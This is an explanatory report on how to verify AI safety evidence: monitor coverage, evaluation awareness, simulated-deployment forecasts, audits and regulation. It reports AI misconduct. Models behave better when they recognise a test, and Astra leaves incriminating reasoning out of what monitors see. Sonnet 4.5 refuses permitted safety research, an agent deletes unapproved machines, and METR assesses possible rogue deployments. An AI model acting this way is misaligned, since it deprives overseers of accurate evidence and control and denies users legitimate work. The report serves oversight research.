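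Seeded tests are good at finding such gaps. If 300 seeds are spread at random over all sessions, the chance that at least one lands in the unmonitored 2% is 99.8%. At ten seeds a day, the first would land there after about five days on average. Seeded tests are likely to miss smaller gaps. If the error affects a single customer with 5,000 sessions, the chance that any of the 300 seeds lands in those sessions is 14%.

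Counting takes less work and is more thorough. If the billing system shows that customers ran 10 million sessions, the monitor should have recorded 10 million verdicts. If it recorded only 9,995,000, the operator can find the missing 5,000 by matching session numbers, without judging any transcripts. The count has to run on a system that the agents cannot change, and somebody has to receive an alert when the totals differ or the count doesn't arrive.

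This still covers only sessions that the operator knows about. Rao and colleagues describe employees who have an approved AI tool but do some of their work through personal accounts on other services. Those sessions appear in neither total, and the operator cannot sample them in an audit or place seeds in them.

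## Whether test results hold in live use

Even if every session gets a verdict, the operator's safety case still relies on a test in which its monitor caught 285 of 300 dangerous actions, and on the assumption that live attempts resemble those 300. All evidence from before release depends on a similar assumption. It can fail because live inputs differ from the test inputs, the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or someone changes the system afterwards.

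### Inputs that differ from the test

Epic, which sells electronic health records to hospitals, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 that the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a probability of 0.63, based on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

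Those patients had 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709), and only about one alert in eight was correct. Wong and colleagues did not define sepsis exactly as Epic had, so part of the gap is a matter of construct validity, but a hospital that bought the model because of the higher figure would still have seen worse performance than it expected.

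Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 to rely less on antibiotic orders, which doctors tend to write once they already suspect an infection. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records. Local training should reduce the mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients, but each hospital then has a slightly different model that needs its own test.

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real-world use. It asked which metrics work, how to detect changes in a device's inputs, and what should trigger a reassessment. The comment period closed that December. The request was not guidance and set no new requirements.

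The operator's monitor could lose accuracy in the same way even if the monitor doesn't change. Suppose that, of the 300 test cases, it caught 270 of the 275 from short sessions and 15 of the 25 from overnight sessions. Its overall recall is 95%. If half of the dangerous actions in live use happen in overnight sessions, its overall recall will fall to about 79%.

The operator can make this correction before release if it has tested both kinds of session and knows their mix in live use. But with only 15 catches out of 25, the 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, at roughly 41% to 77%. Reweighting also can't correct for a kind of session that the test left out.

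Developers can also build tests from failures in live use. After incidents with a model designed for long-running work, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and turned the observed failures into adversarial tests. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This evidence is encouraging because it compares test results with live behaviour, but it covers only failures that somebody had noticed.

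### Models that recognise a test

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research, a failure that would be hard to notice in live use (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each worked as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, where another model played the user and produced the tools' output.

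The tasks included generating training data and choosing monitors to flag live traffic, for goals such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the model under test was told that the research would change it. In every scenario, the model could do the work badly on purpose.

An automated grader flagged a few sessions as sabotage. Human reviewers read some of these and judged every one they read a false alarm, so the Institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do safety research that they described as inappropriate. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the Institute's own staff with real research, which is weak evidence that the refusals were not only a product of the simulation.

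To check how realistic the simulation was, Souly and colleagues used it to rerun tasks from records of their staff's ordinary coding work with Claude Code. They showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from an evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, not far above chance. But the models could reliably distinguish the sabotage scenarios from the staff's real work, often because the scenarios involved sensitive, high-stakes tasks.

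Souly and colleagues therefore separate clues in the environment, such as tool output that looks fake, from clues in the task. Better engineering can remove clues in the environment, but those in the task may be unavoidable, since few models currently do work in which sabotage would matter so much. The near-chance result also covers only one organisation's coding work, so it may not hold in other settings.

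The Institute also measured how often models raised the possibility of a test without being asked. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but the Institute could not read its reasoning, so its result is not comparable with the others.

#### When recognition changes the result

A model that can recognise a test need not behave differently in one. It may remark that a customer's name looks invented and then do the job exactly as it would have done anyway. Let *a* be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it believes it is in a test, and *b* the rate when it doesn't. If it holds that belief in a share *q*<sub>test</sub> of test sessions and *q*<sub>live</sub> of live ones, and the tasks are otherwise the same, then

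live rate − test rate = (*q*<sub>test</sub> − *q*<sub>live</sub>)(*b* − *a*)

Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of test sessions and 5% of live ones, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves 5% of the time. Its misbehavior rate will be 1% in tests and 4.75% in live use. The two rates will match if the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test, or if it is as suspicious in live use as in tests, which might happen if sensitive tasks make it suspicious in both settings.

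Asking a model to classify transcripts as tests or real use gives some idea of how well it can tell them apart, but not of how much its behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested. Measuring that requires changing the model's belief while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns in its internal activity associated with being tested. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, this lowered the share of sessions in which the model mentioned a test from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

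This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the scenarios stayed the same. It suggests some of the model's good behaviour in those tests depended on recognising that they were tests. But suppressing an internal pattern can also disturb other parts of the model's processing, so the experiment needs a comparison in which researchers suppress unrelated patterns just as strongly.

Training meant to improve behaviour can also make a model more aware that it is being evaluated. According to the same wiki, training against scheming cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, while awareness of evaluation rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If those figures include all of the model's awareness, the increase could explain at most 2.2 percentage points of the 12.6-point improvement, but awareness that the model did not express could explain more.

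#### Recent system cards

Outside testers have begun to report that models' awareness of being tested limits what they can conclude. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model's output referred to being evaluated so often that Apollo put little weight on the result, according to a passage of the system card that Ivanov quoted in an online forum. Apollo similarly said of GPT-6 Astra that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, in a statement reported by Transformer, an AI policy publication.

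According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. The true share may be higher, because Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models and may recognise a test without mentioning it.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Such a large drop may well reflect better alignment, but Astra could also be more inclined to behave well when tested, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

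### Continuing real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a method that deals with unfamiliar inputs and recognisable tests together. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in roughly these steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model, from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, and removes identifying details.
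2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply.
3. A grading model labels each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.
4. The developer treats the share of replies with each label as its forecast for live use, and fixes the forecast and the grading instructions in advance.
5. After release, it applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

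Unlike shadow running, this method doesn't require connecting the new model to a live service. It also tests the model on the ordinary mix of homework, recipes and arguments it will receive in use, instead of prompts written to provoke failures.

The simulated conversations also seem hard for models to distinguish from real ones. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in up to 76% of conventional alignment tests.

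In that comparison, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and it might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. Results for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring. When it continued GPT-5.2's conversations in simulation, it mentioned being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 of every 100,000 in real use. These figures would miss any suspicion the model did not write down.

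### Predicted and observed rates

The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The live sample was about 700,000 conversations from the model's second and third weeks in use.

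The table gives some results as incidents per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
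| Stating as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best, since a developer with this forecast would have known before release that false claims about tools were about to triple. The worst error is in the last row, where the forecast was 21 times too low and in the wrong direction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and calculate that a perfectly faithful simulation would have been wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models.

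A developer could forecast without simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Simulation beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the scoring rule that Williams and colleagues had preregistered. They point out that the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and that simulation did better in eight of those. These categories matter most for a release decision, but nobody can identify them until after release, and choosing them afterwards biases the comparison against the assumption of no change.

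Simulation did better against OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the older tests did so in seven. Selecting large changes does not favour either method in the same obvious way, so this is better evidence that simulation adds useful information.

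For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low in eight of the 11 categories that concern prohibited content or sensitive conversations, too high in two and exact in one. A developer that set a limit on such content would therefore need to leave a margin between the forecast and the limit.

The comparison after release also can't reveal failures that the grader misses, because the same grader labels the simulated and the real replies. If it detects only half of the failures in each set, both measured rates are half the true rates and the forecast looks perfect. An accurate forecast shows that the simulation reproduces the failures the grader can detect, so the developer has to measure the grader's recall separately.

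#### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the method to GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecasts that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, that prohibited mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and that false claims of completed work would fall by about 30%. OpenAI tested each change at a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of tests, so if it tested 20 categories, about two would appear to change by chance.

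The card should also have reported how the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 turned out, because forecasts that are never compared with live results are just another set of test results. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since then that it could not make a fair comparison. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the old pipeline until the live results are in.

OpenAI also simulated its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent, and predicted that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of real internal use showed a rise of similar size. In one case, the agent could not find three virtual machines that it had permission to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking and killed their processes. The match between the forecast and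 the monitoring results is some evidence for the method, although some of the sampled sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier.

OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card also reports that the model is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In the GPT-5.6 simulation, the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. If OpenAI did the same for Astra, part of the drop could be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

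### Rare failures, new uses and simulated tools

OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles 10 million messages a month, a failure just below that limit could occur about 50 times a month. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but that requires knowing which conversations are risky. Extrapolating from more common behaviour has the weaknesses already described for rare failures.

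New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find than known ones. The automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, and Williams and colleagues say this was the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT over the period. For GPT-5.4, they concluded that no new type occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. That conclusion depends on their assumption that the audit detects every new type that appears at least ten times in the sample. The calculator hacking result gives the assumption only slight support, because it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

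Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. If a new model can work unattended for a day, users will give it jobs that nobody gave its predecessor. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such jumps in capability. Their simulations stop after generating one reply, so they leave out the user's response, though early experiments with longer simulations did not improve the forecasts.

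The main study also left out business accounts, traffic through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, so a bank that uses the model to process documents can't assume the forecast applies to its traffic.

In one test, mismatched conversations made forecasts less accurate. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Old public data is therefore useful for roughly comparing models, but not accurate enough for an operator to set a limit.

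Agents that use tools are also difficult to test, because the new model might continue a session by deleting files, and the developer can't let it delete real ones. OpenAI therefore uses a model to simulate the tools. It gives the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

Williams and colleagues measured how realistic the simulations were by showing a model a real and a simulated continuation and asking it to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%.

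A simulation can be realistic on average but poor where it matters most. The more the new model departs from what the old one did, for example by looking for credentials that the old one never touched, the less the simulator can copy from the original session and the more it has to invent. A developer should therefore check realism separately for the sessions in which the two models diverge.

### Changes that void earlier results

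A test result applies only to the system tested, and operators often change their systems. OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 while some of its products still used the July versions. It distinguished the versions by month and repeated its assessment for the August release. A customer whose records listed only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could not tell which version its tests covered.

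Knowing a model's version number may not be enough to predict how often it will misbehave in live use. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the misbehaviour rate for the median category varied more during a single model's time in service than between successive models. Changes in the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) and in what people asked may have contributed.

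Repeating every test after every change would take too long, so the operator has to work out which results each change affects. A result should lapse if the change could alter the behaviour it describes. For the overnight agents, that might look like this:

| Change | Results that can usually stand | Results to obtain again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Scripted tests of the sandbox | How often agents attempt dangerous actions; the monitor's recall on the new model's sessions |
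| New system prompt | Scripted tests of the sandbox | How often agents attempt dangerous actions, especially where the instructions changed |
| New tool or permission | Tests of tools that the new one can't affect | Sandbox routes, the list of possible harms, and recall on the new commands |
| Memory between sessions | Tests of sessions that start with an empty memory | Tests that run across several sessions |
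| New monitor or alert threshold | How often agents attempt dangerous actions, if they can't see the monitor's verdicts | Recall and false-alarm rate |

Results from scripted sandbox tests stay valid longest, because a blocked connection fails regardless of which model attempts it, while results about model behaviour go out of date soonest. A new tool can also make an existing one more dangerous. For example, an agent that can read customer records does limited harm if it has no way to send them anywhere, but if it is later given email, the earlier test of its reading permissions is much less reassuring.

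When operators replace a monitor, they can reduce the review work by running the old and new versions on the same recorded sessions and reviewing only the sessions where the two disagree. If the versions differ on 400 of 100,000 sessions, reviewers read those 400 to determine whether the new version is an improvement. This comparison doesn't reveal failures that both versions miss.

In the United States, a manufacturer of AI medical devices can submit a plan to the regulator that describes intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. If the regulator authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An AI operator could likewise choose the tests for a prompt update before anyone writes the update.

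#### Models that learn while in use

All of this assumes that a change happens at a definite moment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, would keep changing as they serve users. An operator can delete a harmful note that an agent has saved, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from a model's weights.

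A model that keeps learning from its users after deployment could lose its safety training without an attack. Suppose users often object to refusals by saying that they are security professionals, and most are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction will gradually refuse less often. After six months, the results of a test run on its first day may no longer hold. The Initiative noted in January 2026 that leading models did not yet learn this way at scale, but that users and businesses both want models that do.

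One of its proposals is a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may move from the version evaluators tested before it has to be tested again. Suppose the tested version refused 98% of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the operator repeats the same requests every week. An alarm set at 31 or more failures to refuse would go off in only about 1% of weeks if nothing had changed, but almost every week if the refusal rate had fallen to 95%.

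The operator has to compare each week's model with the tested version. If the operator compares it with the previous week's model instead, a model that loses a tenth of a percentage point a week will never set off the alarm, even though it loses about five points in a year. The operator should also run the test on a copy and then discard the copy, because a model that learns from every interaction can learn to pass the test. Even then, the bound covers only the kinds of request in the test set.

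The Initiative hopes that interpretability will eventually allow a more direct check. If researchers could identify the 50 internal features that produce refusals, an operator could check after each update that all of them still worked, perhaps before the model's answers changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to follow such features through millions of updates. Until they do, an operator could let a separate copy of the model learn and release it in numbered versions, testing each one first. Users would wait longer for improvements, but the test results would again describe the model they were using.

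## Whose evidence counts and how much is enough

Whenever the operator changes its agents and retests them, it reports the results itself. Suppose a bank is considering letting these agents work on its customers' records overnight. The operator says its monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions, and the bank must decide how much to trust that figure. It should ask who produced the figure, what access they had, what threshold the monitor had to meet, and what happens if the monitor falls short.

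### From a developer's statement to continuing access

If the bank has only the operator's statement, it has to rely entirely on the operator's honesty and competence. A contract that makes the operator liable for a false figure would encourage care, but it wouldn't give the bank a way to check it.

The bank would learn more from a review of the operator's documents. The reviewers might find that the monitor caught only 60% of the test cases from overnight sessions, which is much closer to what the bank needs to know than the 95%. However, they see only what the operator wrote down and chose to share. If the operator ran the test three times and filed only the best result, the documents may not show the other two runs.

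In an outside test, people who don't work for the operator write their own cases and run them against the monitor. They can find out whether the 95% depended on the operator's choice of cases. But they usually test a version the operator supplies, and leave after a few weeks, so they may not know whether the same version runs on the bank's sessions.

Outsiders with continuing access can draw their own samples of live sessions and repeat their tests after each update. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gives another reason for such access in its discussion of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR considers it "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" that a model is not just getting better at evading monitoring.

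| Evidence | Who produces it | What outsiders can see | Who sets the threshold | If the control falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | Developer | The statement | Developer | Outsiders may never find out |
| Review of documents | Developer | Records the developer supplies | Usually the developer | Reviewers can object |
| Outside test | Testers | One version, for a limited time | Testers or customer | Testers report it, if their contract lets them |
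| Continuing access | Outside reviewers | Live records, updates and staff | Both sides, in advance | Approval can lapse at once |

### AVERI's assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) alongside the paper in January 2026.

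| Level | Time and access | What auditors still take on trust | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing of several model versions, with safety filters on or off | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, incident records, interviews and some access to model internals | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company is not deceiving them | $1 million or more | 2026 |
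| AAL-3, high | Years; every model, record and decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has an entirely new way to deceive them | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

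Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. The last two dates assume that large investments begin soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They intend AAL-4 for uses like checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

An AAL-1 auditor could run its own cases against the operator's monitor and report that three weeks of testing revealed no serious weakness. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of the operator's tests, confirm that the tested version was the deployed one, and ask staff what they do when an alert arrives. Only an AAL-3 auditor would watch the monitor long enough to see whether its recall dropped after an update.

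A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the control is poor. An AAL-3 audit might establish almost beyond doubt that the monitor's recall is 45%. A company that advertises its level without the conclusion therefore tells customers very little about how well the control works.

Auditors at higher levels also examine more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor who tested OpenAI's monitors extremely well in early July could still have missed that the monitors were switched off in the evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began.

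Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to become invalid automatically when one of them changes materially. That would stop a company from citing an old audit for a new system. But auditors have no agreed definition of a material change in an AI model, and if every prompt update counted as one, no audit would stay valid for long.

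### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides evidence that falls between the first two levels. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally.

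METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. The evidence came from METR's tests of the shared models and public models, information from the companies, system cards and other published work, and a red-teaming exercise that an Anthropic employee initiated separately.

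METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The companies could not veto the report, which METR calls an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR pointed this out only when it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

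METR says that needing good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. These choices probably all favoured the companies, so the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is more reliable than the reassuring finding that agents could not have made them robust.

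The exercise also had no threshold that a company could fail to meet. "Plausibly" and "highly robust" are judgements, and no company had agreed to change anything if METR reached a worse conclusion.

### Two researchers inside OpenAI

METR later took part in a narrower and more intensive exercise with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine its internal monitoring system. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

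METR and Redwood found several gaps in the system. OpenAI told them it had since patched every gap that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they described the review on 22 October.

The researchers also estimated that the system covered only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal activity by agents running on GPT-5.5 or anything stronger, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If a monitor catches 90% of failures in the activity it covers, and failures are equally common in the rest, it catches between 68% and 85% of all failures. A test of how accurately the monitor classifies the activity it receives would not have revealed this loss, however many cases the test included.

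OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations. The reviewers expect future evaluations to be more transparent. For now, OpenAI's engineers have evidence they can act on, but a customer such as the bank knows only that there were gaps and that OpenAI says it closed the important ones.

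The review covered the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while the researchers worked. The findings are strong evidence about that version, because people with access to the code found the gaps themselves, but much weaker evidence about the system OpenAI runs now. Customers would learn more from a follow-up review that tests the fixes than from a second general summary.

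### What the rules demand

Outsiders got this access because OpenAI agreed to it. A law can require evidence from reluctant companies, but current rules differ on whether a control must exist, be documented or be shown to work.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring live measurement, though only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide on loans, social benefits or medical care (Fortune, 2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, as amended in July 2026, the provider of such a system must write a monitoring plan, and must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. But the provider does this evaluation itself, and the article sets no maximum miss rate.

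The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, so some providers may have only three months to use them before their duties start.

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. In its safety and security chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), signatories "recognise the importance of continuously assessing" the effectiveness of their safeguards. This wording concerns whether safeguards work, but it does not require signatories to pass an assessment. Fortune reports that the Code also tells developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing. According to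 the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, accessing models or recalling them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

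Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the California law but adds an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must follow a published framework and hire an auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028. These duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

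The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards are effective.

However, the Illinois law doesn't set a minimum effectiveness for safeguards. A developer that promises in its framework only to review its monitor regularly could pass an audit with 45% recall, while one that promises 90% recall could fail with 85%. That gives developers a reason to promise less. An auditor might use the assessment of internal controls to test operating effectiveness as well as design, but the law doesn't clearly require this.

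The law also concerns only catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The bank could lose many customers' records without reaching either threshold.

Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that calls for internal controls, an external auditor to review them, and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

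| Rule | Who produces the evidence | What it asks of a control | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72, EU AI Act | Provider | Documented monitoring, with performance data from live use | The article itself sets no penalty |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, with access for outside evaluators | Documented, with continuing assessment of its effectiveness | The Commission can enforce the underlying rules |
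| California SB 53 | Developer | Documented, and operated as the framework says | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer and a yearly auditor | Documented, and audited for compliance | Civil penalties |
| White House accord | Companies and an external auditor | Existence | No legal consequence |

### What developers promise in their frameworks

California and Illinois hold developers to frameworks the developers write themselves, so the laws are only as demanding as those frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the safety organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

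Risk treatment is the category closest to the bank's question. It includes safeguards on deployed models and whether the developer commits to verifying that they keep working. The median score in this category was 21%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many companies could improve by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

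The scores measure what companies commit to on paper, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also involves judgement. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier proposal by one of their own team, Siméon Campos, and a different benchmark might have produced a different ranking. But written commitments are what matter for a law that enforces them.

They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The Illinois law should make this harder to do quietly, because a developer that materially changes its framework will have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

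### Fixed thresholds and case-by-case judgement

Regulators could strengthen these frameworks by requiring numerical thresholds. Stelling and colleagues favour paired thresholds, under which a developer must pause if its model reaches a stated level of risk and its safeguards can't reach a stated level of effectiveness. For example, a developer might promise to release a model that can help a novice build a weapon only if skilled red-teamers need at least 500 hours to defeat its safeguards. Outsiders could then predict the developer's decision, check whether it kept its promise and notice if it later cut the figure to 200 hours.

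Critics of fixed numbers worry about false precision. Suppose a rule requires 90% recall and the operator tests its monitor on 300 cases. A monitor with a true recall of 88% has about a one in six chance of passing by catching at least 270. If the operator can run five such tests, each with new cases, and report only the best, the chance rises to about 60%. The reported 90% would then reflect the number of tests run more than the monitor's actual recall.

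A stricter rule can fix much of this. If the operator has to show with 95% confidence that recall is above 90%, the monitor must catch at least 279 of the 300 cases. The monitor with 88% recall would then pass only about 0.3% of the time, while one with 95% recall would pass about 95% of the time. An auditor would have to count every attempt, including failed ones.

Statistics can't prevent an operator from choosing easy cases. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose the metrics and criteria, and to keep operators from gaming them. A single threshold may also not suit every use. A monitor with 85% recall might be adequate for agents in a sandbox with good backups, while 95% might be far too low for agents that can make irreversible payments.

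That is the best argument for judging each case separately. But it is risky for the developer to make the judgement after seeing the result. A team that hoped for 90% and measured 86% a week before release can easily find reasons why 86% is enough, and some of those reasons may be valid. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of discretion throughout the frameworks, in phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let them all lower their standards together.

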